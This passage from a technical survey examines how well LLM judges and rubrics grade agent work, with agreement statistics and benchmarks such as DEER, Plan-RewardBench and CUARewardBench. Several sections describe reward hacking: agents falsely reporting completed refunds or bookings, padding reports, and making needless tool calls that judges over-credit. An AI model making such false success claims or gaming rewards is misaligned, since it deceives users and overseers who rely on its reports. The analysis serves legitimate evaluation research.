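After the agent opens the source file for the weekly report, filtering the rows correctly might lead to an average score of 0.8, while its usual choices lead to 0.6. The correct filter would then earn the difference, +0.2. The judge still grades the final result but no longer has to identify which step mattered.

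Restarting from every step would take far too many runs. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 restarts to study one failed attempt. Yan and colleagues therefore restart only from selected states, then train a second model on the results to predict how much credit each action deserves in ordinary attempts. On 337 editing requests, their method raised a 9-billion-parameter agent's score from 2.09 to 2.21 out of five, while GRPO raised it to 2.11. For a 2-billion-parameter agent, their method raised the score from 1.85 to 1.98, while GRPO lowered it to 1.75. The approach would suit editing spreadsheets as well as videos, but not tasks whose steps can't be undone.

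## How closely do rubric scores agree with human judgement?

Restarting an agent narrows what the judge has to decide, but the judge still grades the finished work, and the quality of those grades limits the quality of training. Comparing the grades with human judgement raises three questions: whether the judge applies a single criterion the way people do, whether the total score ranks finished work as people would, and whether people agree with one another closely enough to serve as a standard. A rubric can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a judge can mark every criterion exactly as a manager would and still give a bad report full marks because the rubric doesn't cover the report's main fault.

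### Why 85% agreement can be poor

Studies often report the percentage of verdicts on which two raters agree, which can look high simply because nearly everything passes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that the raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Suppose a judge and a manager each check the same 200 criteria on a batch of weekly reports. Both mark 90% of the criteria as met, and they agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%:

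| | Manager: met | Manager: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Judge: not met | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

If the judge and the manager assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would agree on "met" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and on "not met" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The judge found only five of the 20 failures that the manager found. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the manager 90% of the time, more than this one does, but its kappa would be 0.

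Missed failures are especially costly in training, because the agent learns from the criteria that some attempts fail.

Kappa, however, depends on how common failures are. If both raters had marked half the criteria as met, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. If the manager marks all 30 reports as meeting a criterion and a judge agrees on 29, kappa is 0. A low kappa can mean a poor judge or a sample with too few failures to test the judge, so it helps to have the raw agreement as well.

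### Does the judge apply a criterion as people do?

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent checks. It is a benchmark for research agents with about 300 criteria per question. Each criterion requires the report to cover one particular relationship between two subjects. For a report on the history of roguelike computer games, one criterion is about how the game *Hack* moved to other platforms and gained graphical tiles.

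Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 report-criterion pairs from 12 reports on different subjects. For each pair, two annotators labelled the criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing each other's labels or the judges' verdicts, and a third settled any disagreement. The kappa between the two initial sets of labels was 0.841, which is high for a choice among three labels.

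Huang and colleagues then compared three judges with the settled labels, using *macro-F1* instead of kappa. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge was right when it used that label with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the 200-criteria example, F1 is 0.92 for "met" and 0.25 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.58.

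| Judge | Two labels (satisfied or not) | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

The judge's 0.893 and the annotators' 0.841 are different statistics, so they don't show that the judge outperforms the annotators. The judge also has the easier comparison, because it is measured against labels that a third person has already corrected.

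The two columns show that all the judges did worse when they had to separate partial from full satisfaction, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from second place to last. Three labels are harder to match than two, but the annotators still matched each other well. A reward that gives half marks, such as DR Tulu's 0, 0.5 or 1, therefore relies on a distinction that judges draw less reliably than people do. Huang and colleagues count partial satisfaction as a failure in their scores.

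These criteria are among the easiest to check, because the required statement is either in the report or missing. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of criteria while studying what happens when a user tells a model to answer as, for example, a cardiologist or a data scientist. A judge, Qwen3.5-397B, marked the responses against yes-or-no checklists written for each task. Three people then applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of responses, in random order and without knowing which response had been given a role, producing 2,443 checklist judgements.

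Kappa between the judge and each of the three people was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70. Between the people it was 0.62, so on the whole the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The average hides large differences between kinds of criteria:

| What the criteria cover | Kappa, judge with each person (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|
| Perspective of the assigned role | 0.77 to 0.83 |
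| Expert depth | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Complete, usable procedure | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Correctness in the field | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| No unsupported specifics | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| Consistency with earlier turns | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Suitable tone and genre | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Consistent style | 0.06 to 0.51 |

Ji and colleagues attribute the pattern to how observable the criteria are. A reader can point to a missing step in a procedure, but has to form an opinion about whether the tone suits the audience. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another about tone and style, so the low figures are not due only to the judge.

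Disagreement over unsupported specifics has a different cause. Neither the judge nor the human raters looked anything up, so they had to decide whether the conversation gave enough support for a statistic or a citation. Two managers might likewise disagree about whether a 92% completion rate looks well supported until they open the source rows. Better evidence could settle many of these disputes, though not those about tone.

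Good agreement on a criterion also doesn't guarantee that a judge can detect small differences. Ji and colleagues had four judge models from different companies score the same 200 pairs of responses. Assigning a role raised all four judges' scores for the completeness of procedures, by 0.49 to 0.63 points on a five-point scale. On correctness, where Qwen had agreed well with people, two judges' scores rose by 0.02 and 0.08 points, while the other two judges' scores fell by 0.07 and 0.15. This disagreement matters for GRPO, which can turn differences this small into full-sized advantages.

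### The same verdicts can give different totals

The formula that combines the judge's marks for each criterion affects how well the total score matches people's opinions. To measure this effect directly, Huang and colleagues had three experts rate each of 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Six agents had written the reports in answer to 12 questions, and the experts didn't know which agent had written a report or how it had scored.

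The criteria for each question form a tree that branches from the main subject into ten research directions and then into more detailed facts. The breadth score gives every direction equal weight, so a direction with many criteria can't dominate. The depth score rewards a report for following a chain of related facts, with less credit for the later facts if a link in the middle is missing. The total is

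total = √(breadth × depth),

so a report can't make up for very poor depth with breadth alone.

Huang and colleagues compared the tree-based total with the experts' overall ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.83. It was 0.60 when they used the same verdicts from the judge but ignored the tree and counted the satisfied criteria.

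That plain count resembles the share of criteria met, which CoreCraft and Ministral 3 used as a training reward. The formula probably matters less for a rubric with seven criteria than for one with 300, where a single well-covered topic can add dozens of points. The experts rated breadth and depth as well as overall quality, which may have led them to weigh those two qualities as the formula does. Even so, a developer whose total scores disagree with human ratings should try changing the weights before replacing the judge.

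### DEER and the case for finer criteria

Many developers split a broad criterion into small ones because they assume a judge applies small ones more accurately. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields, to test how splitting criteria affects agreement with experts. Its rubric applies the same 101 fine-grained items to every report. One item is whether the report uses technical terms consistently after defining them.

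Experts also wrote guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report should contain. For a task on value iteration, a method for finding the best decisions in a step-by-step problem, the report must show that the method converges whether rewards are positive or negative, as long as they are bounded and future rewards are discounted. The guidance takes priority over the general items, so the judge is not allowed to give a high score to a report that misses a relevant requirement.

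To compare rubric scores with human judgement, Han and colleagues chose 45 reports from five research systems, three for each of 15 tasks. Two experts in the subject independently rated each report overall from 1 to 5, spending an average of an hour and a half per report. Five judge models scored the same reports using four setups, each adding one component to the last. The table gives the average over the five judges. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and the last column shows how often the judge and the experts put two reports on the same task in the same order.

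| Scoring method | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.63 | 0.59 | 68% |
| Five broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 77% |
| Fine-grained items | 0.64 | 0.59 | 76% |
| Fine-grained items and expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.71 | 84% |
| One expert compared with the other | 0.81 | 0.74 | 79% |

Splitting the five dimensions into fine items lowered both correlations slightly, and adding the guidance raised them to their highest values. Han and colleagues computed each correlation over the three reports on one task, then averaged over the 15 tasks. With three reports and no ties, the rank correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping the top two reports in one task would lower an otherwise perfect judge's average by 0.03, as much as the average rank correlation fell here. The drop is therefore too small to establish that fine items do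 harm, but they brought no visible benefit by themselves and require far more scoring.

The judges also agreed less with one another when they used the fine items. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, fell from 0.66 with the broad dimensions to 0.58 with the items, then rose to 0.74 with the guidance. The judges are models and could all share a mistake, but their agreement with the experts moved in the same direction.

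Han and colleagues got a Pearson correlation of 0.73 when they combined the guidance with the fine items. With the guidance alone, the correlation was 0.63, no higher than with the items alone. The guidance is itself a list of detailed requirements, so the most detailed version did best, and these results don't show that broad criteria are better.

The fixed items describe a good report in general, while the guidance supplies subject knowledge that the judge may lack. A judge that doesn't know when value iteration converges can work through all 101 items and miss the same mathematical error every time. If "the analysis is sound" is split into ten smaller items, the judge still doesn't know what a sound analysis of this problem would conclude. Much of the benefit in *Rubrics as Rewards* likewise came from the information in a reference answer. For the weekly report, one criterion that gives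 the correct rate of 78% is more useful than five about how figures are presented.

### Has a judge matched the experts?

The best of DEER's five judges, GPT-5.2, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the experts, the same as one expert's correlation with the other. That looks like human-level grading, but the comparison favours the judge. Its scores go up against the average of two experts, in which some of their individual errors cancel out, while each expert goes up against a single colleague. If the experts' errors are independent and equally large, a third expert would correlate with the average of the other two at about

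0.81 / √((1 + 0.81) / 2) = 0.85.

GPT-5.2 is slightly below that. Han and colleagues also used these same 45 reports to pick it as the best of five, so its result would probably be a little lower on new ones. The weakest judge by this measure, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 0.63.

A gap of this size matters little for ranking research systems, but training requires finer distinctions. The three reports on each task came from different systems and could differ a lot in quality, whereas a GRPO group contains attempts by a single policy, which tend to be more alike. Benchmarks of trajectory pairs test these finer distinctions more directly.

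### When experts read the criterion differently

Human judgement is a less reliable standard in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026). The paper evaluates ChatInvent, an agent that AstraZeneca's researchers use to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five specialists in AI for chemistry scored 30 of its outputs on four criteria, using the same written definitions as the LLM judges.

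The specialists agreed fairly well about completeness, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.63. They agreed less about relevance, clarity of structure and *scope adherence*, where kappa was between 0.12 and 0.27. Scope adherence is whether the agent stays within its intended role and uses its abilities appropriately, and the specialists could label it below, on or above target. One specialist marked only one of the 30 outputs as below target, while another marked 13.

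Granqvist and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different interpretations of the rubric. If an agent crashes halfway through a task, one reader might say it failed to use its abilities properly, while another might say it stayed within its scope. A majority vote produces a single label but doesn't settle which reading is right. In this study, the majority label was usually the lenient one, so a judge tuned to match it would learn to be lenient too. Rewriting the definition to include the crash as an example would help more than collecting more votes.

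Some human disagreement arises because individual graders are inconsistent. Each specialist graded five of the outputs twice and gave the same mark both times in 82% of cases on average. A judge is therefore unlikely to agree with the specialists much more often than they agree with themselves.

Here too, comparing judges with a majority vote makes them look better than they are relative to experts. Suppose each of five experts gives the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, but an equally accurate judge agrees with the majority of the five 77% of the time. Granqvist and colleagues found that their judges agreed with the majority more closely than pairs of specialists agreed with each other, and they warn against reading much into this.

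Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chosen judge, differed from the majority on completeness in seven of the 30 cases, and was stricter in all seven. In four of them, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column that the instructions called for. In two of those four, a specialist had also noticed the missing column but still marked the output complete. The judge followed the wording, while the specialists considered whether a chemist could use the result. On clarity of structure, the judge was more generous than the majority in all four cases where they differed. That criterion ignores content, so even an output containing only an error message could pass as clear.

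A consistent difference like this matters less for GRPO than it might seem, because subtracting the same amount from every attempt's score leaves the advantages unchanged. Strictness on only some attempts is a problem because it changes the advantages, and the agent then learns to add the column whether or not anyone needs it.

The researchers also set aside 20 of the marked outputs for tuning the judge. The tuned version's prompt includes eight marked examples. On the remaining ten outputs, its average alignment with the specialists' majority verdict, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. That is equivalent to moving five of 40 verdicts one step closer to the specialists. The improvement was easy to make, but ten outputs is a very small test.

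### Asking people to approve the judge's verdict

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked the judge that graded its research agent by showing people the judge's verdicts, whereas people in the studies above reached their own without seeing the judge's. Five annotators with research experience read ten reports together with the judge's score and explanation for each of 254 criteria. They marked each score and its explanation as reasonable or unreasonable, and 97.5% of the 1,270 judgements were "reasonable".

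Asking annotators whether they agree with a judge's score and explanation is a much weaker test than blind scoring. On a ten-point scale, a 7 and an 8 may both seem reasonable, so an annotator can approve a score they wouldn't have given. A fluent explanation also draws the annotator's attention to the evidence the judge cited and away from anything it missed. If the judge writes that the weekly report "clearly states the completion rate", an annotator who hasn't opened the source file has little reason to object.

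In the counts that Shi and colleagues publish, all five annotators approved the judge's verdict on 225 of the criteria. The 32 objections were spread over the other 29, so on at least 26 of those only one annotator objected. Shi and colleagues report an agreement of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that stays high when almost all the answers are the same. Fleiss's kappa for the same counts would be below 0.1. Both numbers are correct, because annotators seldom objected and hardly ever to the same verdict. The study supports the claim that the judge's explanations look sensible to readers, but it doesn't show how often those readers would have given the same score.

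### Judges that prefer the model's version

A judge may also prefer the same kind of writing as a model. Meta described evidence of this in a September 2026 blog post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text*. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Meta's researchers took published computer-science papers, removed a section such as the abstract or the introduction, and had a model write a replacement, which a judge then compared with the original.

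Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and asked the writers to stay within about 15% of the original length, so neither position nor length explains the result.

Adding a rubric made matters worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task in the usual way, the model's section scored higher than the expert's in every comparison. Sections tended to gain points for breadth, and experts tended to lose points for leaving things out on purpose. An introduction that sets up one idea well therefore scores lower than one that summarises the whole paper, and an agent trained on such a rubric would learn to write the summary.

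To fix this, Meta revises the instructions a model follows to write its rubrics until the experts' passages get the higher scores. The researchers then train a writer against the new rubrics and repeat the process to find weaknesses that the improved writer exposes. In a preliminary run with 52 sections from 13 papers, the human sections in the validation papers went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76 over seven rounds of revision.

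The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B against these expert-aligned rubrics. Its paper sections scored 9.6 or higher on each of three rubrics, on a scale where the human originals score 10. Its Wikipedia articles improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training.

People supplied just 38 ratings. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the trained Qwen to the untrained one 16 to 2. For short stories, readers preferred the trained model 19 to 1. Splits that lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, so the training did improve the writing in these readers' judgement.

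But none of the 38 ratings compares a model's section with an expert's original. Novaknown reports no human check of the pairs behind the 63.5% to 84.6% either. The conclusion that the judges were wrong assumes that a published expert's version is better. That's plausible for most papers but surely false for some, since plenty of published abstracts are bad. The revised rubrics depend on the same assumption, because they are based on who wrote a passage rather than on anyone's opinion of it. They could end up rewarding human authors' bad habits as well as their good ones. Blind ratings of the same pairs by experts who wrote neither version would show how often the judges' preference was a mistake.

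## Can reward models tell a better trajectory from a worse one?

A judge that grades finished reports much as experts do may still be poor at grading the trajectories that produced them. A trajectory can include dozens of tool calls, most of which barely affect the result, and can mix good steps with bad ones. An agent might filter out the wrong rows, notice the mistake and fix it, and the judge has to recognize that the later step corrects the earlier one.

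The agent's own account may also be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,730 failed attempts at the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. It distinguishes *false successes*, where the agent's last message reports something that never happened, such as a processed refund, from *honest failures*, where the agent admits that it couldn't finish or hands the customer to a person. GPT-5 agreed with human labels in 83.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% for a program that only searched for typical phrases.

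### How researchers test a judge

Researchers collect attempts by several agents, get a label for each one from people or the environment, and compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. Some tests use pairs and count how often the judge picks the better trajectory, so random guessing scores 50%. Others use single attempts labelled as successes or failures. In these tests, a *false pass* is a failed attempt that the judge accepts, and a *false fail* is a successful attempt that it rejects. *Precision* is the share of attempts accepted by the judge that succeeded, and *recall* is the share of successful attempts that it accepted.

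Suppose 20 of 100 weekly reports are correct, and a judge passes 15 of those and 10 wrong ones. It classifies 85 of the 100 reports correctly, but its precision is only 60%.

The labels contain mistakes too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 931 attempts at smartphone tasks, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of them before discussion. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 attempts that experts had labelled successful for AgentRewardBench, an earlier test using web agents, and found that eight had failed by the paper's definition of success.

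### Plan-RewardBench

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, which contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same request and tools. The pairs cover complex planning (484 pairs), recovery from tool errors (361), requests for which the tools are irrelevant or missing (275) and requests the agent should refuse for safety reasons (51).

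About 70% of the trajectories are unedited attempts by various models. Another 8% contain faults that a program inserted, such as a dropped budget limit or a blind repeat of a failed call. For the remaining 22%, a language model rewrote part of what the agent said in a good trajectory but left the tool calls and results unchanged. In the weekly report, such an edit could change the final figure to 92% while the spreadsheet output above it still shows 78%.

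A panel of judges, using Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored every trajectory from 1 to 5. The researchers paired high scorers with lower ones and kept a pair only if a separate direct comparison confirmed the preference. They also tried to match the two trajectories in each pair by length. This worked for most categories, but in the safety category the rejected trajectories are on average almost twice as long as the preferred ones.

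Two people then independently compared 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the category. This doesn't measure how often people agreed with the panel, so a judge's accuracy on this benchmark is mainly its agreement with two strong models.

The test compares scalar reward models, which score each trajectory separately, with generative reward models and general-purpose judges, which read both trajectories and choose the better one. The researchers gave the generative models and judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy for selected models, and the average covers seven categories, four of them types of planning.

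| Model | Type | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Tools irrelevant or missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General judge | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General judge | 47.5% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | General judge | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% | 68.5% |
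| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 62.1% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% | 66.5% |

Overall, the best general judge beats the best scalar model by less than a point, but their strengths differ. The scalar models do well on error recovery, where the tool's error message is visible in the text, but are close to chance on safety. GPT-5 leads on safety but scores 45.8% on the hardest planning pairs, which is no better than guessing. There are only 73 of those pairs, so the score doesn't show that it tends to pick the worse plan.

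Some of the mistakes follow a pattern that an agent could exploit. Judges tended to prefer unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer, and to give an agent credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything. They also missed updated instructions. If a manager asks halfway through for the design team's completion rate instead of the whole company's, a judge may still reward the agent for calculating the company-wide rate correctly.

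### What happens on long trajectories

Accuracy stayed fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for judges that compare two trajectories, probably because they have to process both at once, and more gradually for the scalar models.

The drop above 32,000 tokens probably rests on few pairs, because even in the category with the longest trajectories, the two in a pair total about 13,000 tokens on average. The results also differ when the pairs are grouped by number of turns. On trajectories of 16 to 20 turns, the general judges averaged 71.8% and the scalar models 64.8%. Beyond 30 turns, the judges averaged 65.8%, but the scalar models dropped to 52.0%. The judges seem to have more trouble with long tool outputs than with long sequences of actions.

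Plan-RewardBench scores help predict how well a model chooses among an agent's attempts. In a separate test, an agent made four attempts at each tool-use task, and five of the evaluated models each chose which attempt to submit. Random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect choice would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, about half the possible gain over random choice, while a weak judge that scored 50.7% on Plan-RewardBench reached 49.4. This supports using the benchmark to select a judge for choosing among attempts, but GRPO training usually requires a separate score for each attempt, which most judges in the test never had to give.

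### CUARewardBench: judging from screenshots

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. It contains expert labels for 272 whole trajectories and 346 single steps, drawn from seven agents' attempts at tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A trajectory counts as a success if the computer ends up in the requested state without harmful side effects, and a step counts as good if it makes success more likely. The experts labelled only important steps, including bad ones that looked sensible, and largely left out redundant steps because they were hard to identify reliably.

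Judges saw the state of the computer only through screenshots. The best of the seven models tested was GLM-4.5V, an open model with 106 billion parameters:

| What GLM-4.5V assessed | Precision | Recall | Failed attempts or bad steps it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, lenient prompt | 76.8% | 92.8% | 29.3% |
| Trajectory, strict prompt | 82.9% | 77.0% | 16.5% |
| Step, seeing only the record so far | 64.0% | 89.0% | 55.5% |
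| Step, seeing the whole trajectory | 69.5% | 66.1% | 32.3% |

For whole trajectories, the strict prompt almost halved the false passes but more than tripled the false fails, from 7% to 23%. Overall accuracy barely changed. The judge did worse on single steps in every respect, and it accepted more than half of the bad ones when it wasn't shown what happened next. Showing it the whole trajectory probably helped, although the two prompts for steps also differ in other ways.

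The team examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes. The most common were reasoning errors, with 19 cases. In one, the judge recognized that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, but then reasoned its way to the wrong verdict. The judge misread the screen in 16 cases and misunderstood an action in nine. In eight it lacked knowledge of the software, for example when an agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text. Only one mistake came from missing evidence, because the screenshots couldn't show whether a compressed image was under 600 KB.

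Combining judges made the verdicts more reliable. The team ran three combinations of model and prompt and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, but judging by the published rates, the method gave no verdict on about a third of the trajectories. The team didn't use this method in training and noted that the discarded trajectories might be the most valuable to learn from.

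### Checking the judge's criticisms

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had people assess whether judges' criticisms of individual agent steps were sound. Three judges reviewed customer-service and data-science trajectories, flagged steps as errors and explained why. Annotators marked each of 1,131 flags as correct, correctly placed but poorly reasoned, or unwarranted. On a sample that all three annotators labelled, agreement was about 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

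| Judge | Steps flagged | Right place | Right place and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B, no separate reasoning | 248 | 87% | 60% |

These percentages pool the published counts. Pisupati and colleagues give about 88% and 65% for the strongest judge. On either set of figures, a step that a good judge flags usually has something wrong with it, but the explanation is inadequate in roughly a quarter of cases. A developer who feeds critiques back to an agent, as Reagent-U does, would pass on many of these inadequate explanations.

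Because annotators looked only at flagged steps, the table doesn't show how many errors the judges missed. GPT-OSS with high effort correctly located 362 errors and Qwen3 only 216. If the judges covered the same steps, as the paper's comparison assumes, Qwen3 found at most about 60% of the errors.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests directly for missed errors. Its GPA (goal, plan, action) framework uses a separate judge for each aspect of the agent's work, such as plan quality, tool calling or efficiency. The researchers took 117 records of a research agent in which experts had already marked the errors, and used 58 to develop the judges and 59 to test them. In the test records, the judges together found 267 of the 281 marked errors, while a single general judge found 154. Three annotators verified whether the judges had caught each error.

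Using six judges also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Only 37% of the plan-quality judge's detections and 52% of the plan-adherence judge's matched an error of that type marked by experts. The true figures are probably higher, since the experts' list was incomplete.

The judges detected 95% of the errors, but on a three-level scale their scores matched human scores in only 73.1% of cases on average. One annotator scored each record and another checked it. Agreement ranged from 88% for logical consistency to 36% for efficiency. Jia and colleagues suspect that the efficiency judge lowered scores for faults unrelated to efficiency.

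### Over-crediting and RubricForge

*Over-crediting* is a judge's tendency to pass failed attempts, often because the agent describes them well. In an example from *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026), an airline agent's booking call returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. A judge with a generic rubric passed the attempt.

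Their method, RubricForge, revises the rubric using attempts whose outcomes are known. The judge marks a batch of attempts with the current rubric. A language model then reads the attempts it misjudged and their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe evidence that would have led to the right verdict. The program keeps versions that do at least as well on separate validation attempts, then freezes the best one. The judge's parameters never change, and at test time it receives only the trajectory.

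On 62 test attempts from τ-bench, the judge passed nine of the 52 failures with the generic rubric and six with the revised one, which corrected the airline case and two similar ones. That is a third fewer false passes, although the paper describes it as over-crediting about half as often, and a difference of three cases could easily be chance. On WebShop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

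With either rubric, the judge also rejected eight of the ten successful τ-bench attempts. Even with the revised rubric, six of the eight attempts it passed had failed, so the judge is useless as a training reward. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, and Quinn and colleagues didn't test a stronger one. Learning criteria from known mistakes is a sensible idea, but this experiment provides little evidence of how well it works with a capable judge.

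Rosset and colleagues provide better evidence that rubrics can reduce over-crediting. Their Universal Verifier for web agents writes a rubric from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria. For each criterion, it then selects the most relevant screenshots and checks them against the agent's claims. The table compares it with two earlier judges on 106 attempts that outside annotators had labelled:

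| Judge | Failures it passed | Successes it failed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

Giving the WebVoyager judge a stronger model roughly halved its false passes, and the verifier's design reduced false passes much further. On another 140 attempts, the verifier passed only 1% of failures, but its developers had used those attempts to refine it. The tradeoff is that the verifier also fails some successful attempts, though the rate is uncertain because the published figures imply only about 18 successes.

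People also give trajectories too much credit. After the annotators read the verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. In many cases the verifier had pointed to a failure they had missed, though some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

Some recent judges are more likely to reject a success than to pass a failure. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general-purpose language models judged 292 web trajectories from AgentRewardBench with a precision of 77–89% and a recall of only 35–65%. Those ranges imply that no model passed more than about 9% of the failures. However, the same judges were poor at spotting unintended side effects, so they might still give full marks to an agent that changed the wrong customer's record while issuing a correct refund.

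### Why false passes do more harm in training

Quinn and colleagues argue that a false fail costs a retry, while a false pass certifies a broken agent. For training, the difference depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose it passes a share a of all failures and rejects a share b of all successes, regardless of how the agent worked. An agent that succeeds with probability s then earns an average reward of

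s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − b).

As long as the rates of false passes and false fails add up to less than 1, an agent that succeeds more often still gets more reward on average. An increase in either rate weakens that incentive equally, so random false passes are no worse than random false fails.

Over-crediting is systematic because it favours behaviour the agent can choose. Suppose an agent completes a difficult refund in 10% of attempts and otherwise admits failure. If the judge rejects 30% of the successes and never passes an admitted failure, honest work earns an average reward of 0.07. If the judge also accepts 17% of false claims that the refund went through, the agent can average 0.17 by making that claim without attempting the refund. Training then favours the false claim, and the judge's error rate rises as such claims become more common.

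A consistent false fail usually does less damage. If the judge wrongly rejects refunds made through one valid procedure, the agent learns to use another. But if a task has only one valid method, the agent may learn to avoid completing it.

False passes also make up a larger share of rewarded attempts when most attempts fail. At the rates in the table, the Universal Verifier would pass about 12 of the 18 successes and 7 of the 88 failures, so more than a third of the attempts it rewarded would be failures. On easy tasks, where most attempts succeed, false fails would be more common than false passes.

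Wang, Gu and colleagues tested the effect on training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter phone agent using GRPO with four sources of reward, then measured success with the environment's own checker:

| Source of reward | Agent's best success rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's checker | 54.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 92.2% |
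| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges, but GPT-5.2 made fewer false passes, and the agent trained with it did 2.7 points better. This is weak support for the argument, since the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the final checkpoint. GPT-5-mini made more false passes than GPT-5.2, but the agent trained with it did better, apparently because GPT-5-mini recognised many more of the successes. A judge can therefore be too strict. When six judging methods voted, for example, requiring three votes for a pass gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall, while requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. The researchers didn't train agents with either rule, so it is unclear which would make the better reward.

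## How do agents exploit rubric rewards, and what reduces it?

Two kinds of failure let training raise an agent's rubric score without improving its work. In the first, the judge credits a criterion that the output doesn't meet. For example, an agent writes "we counted every task in the source file" in a weekly report, and the judge accepts that as proof of the count. In the second, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters. If no criterion mentions length, an agent can surround the correct completion rate with six pages of padding without losing points. A better judge helps only with the first kind of failure.

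### How much of the new credit is false?

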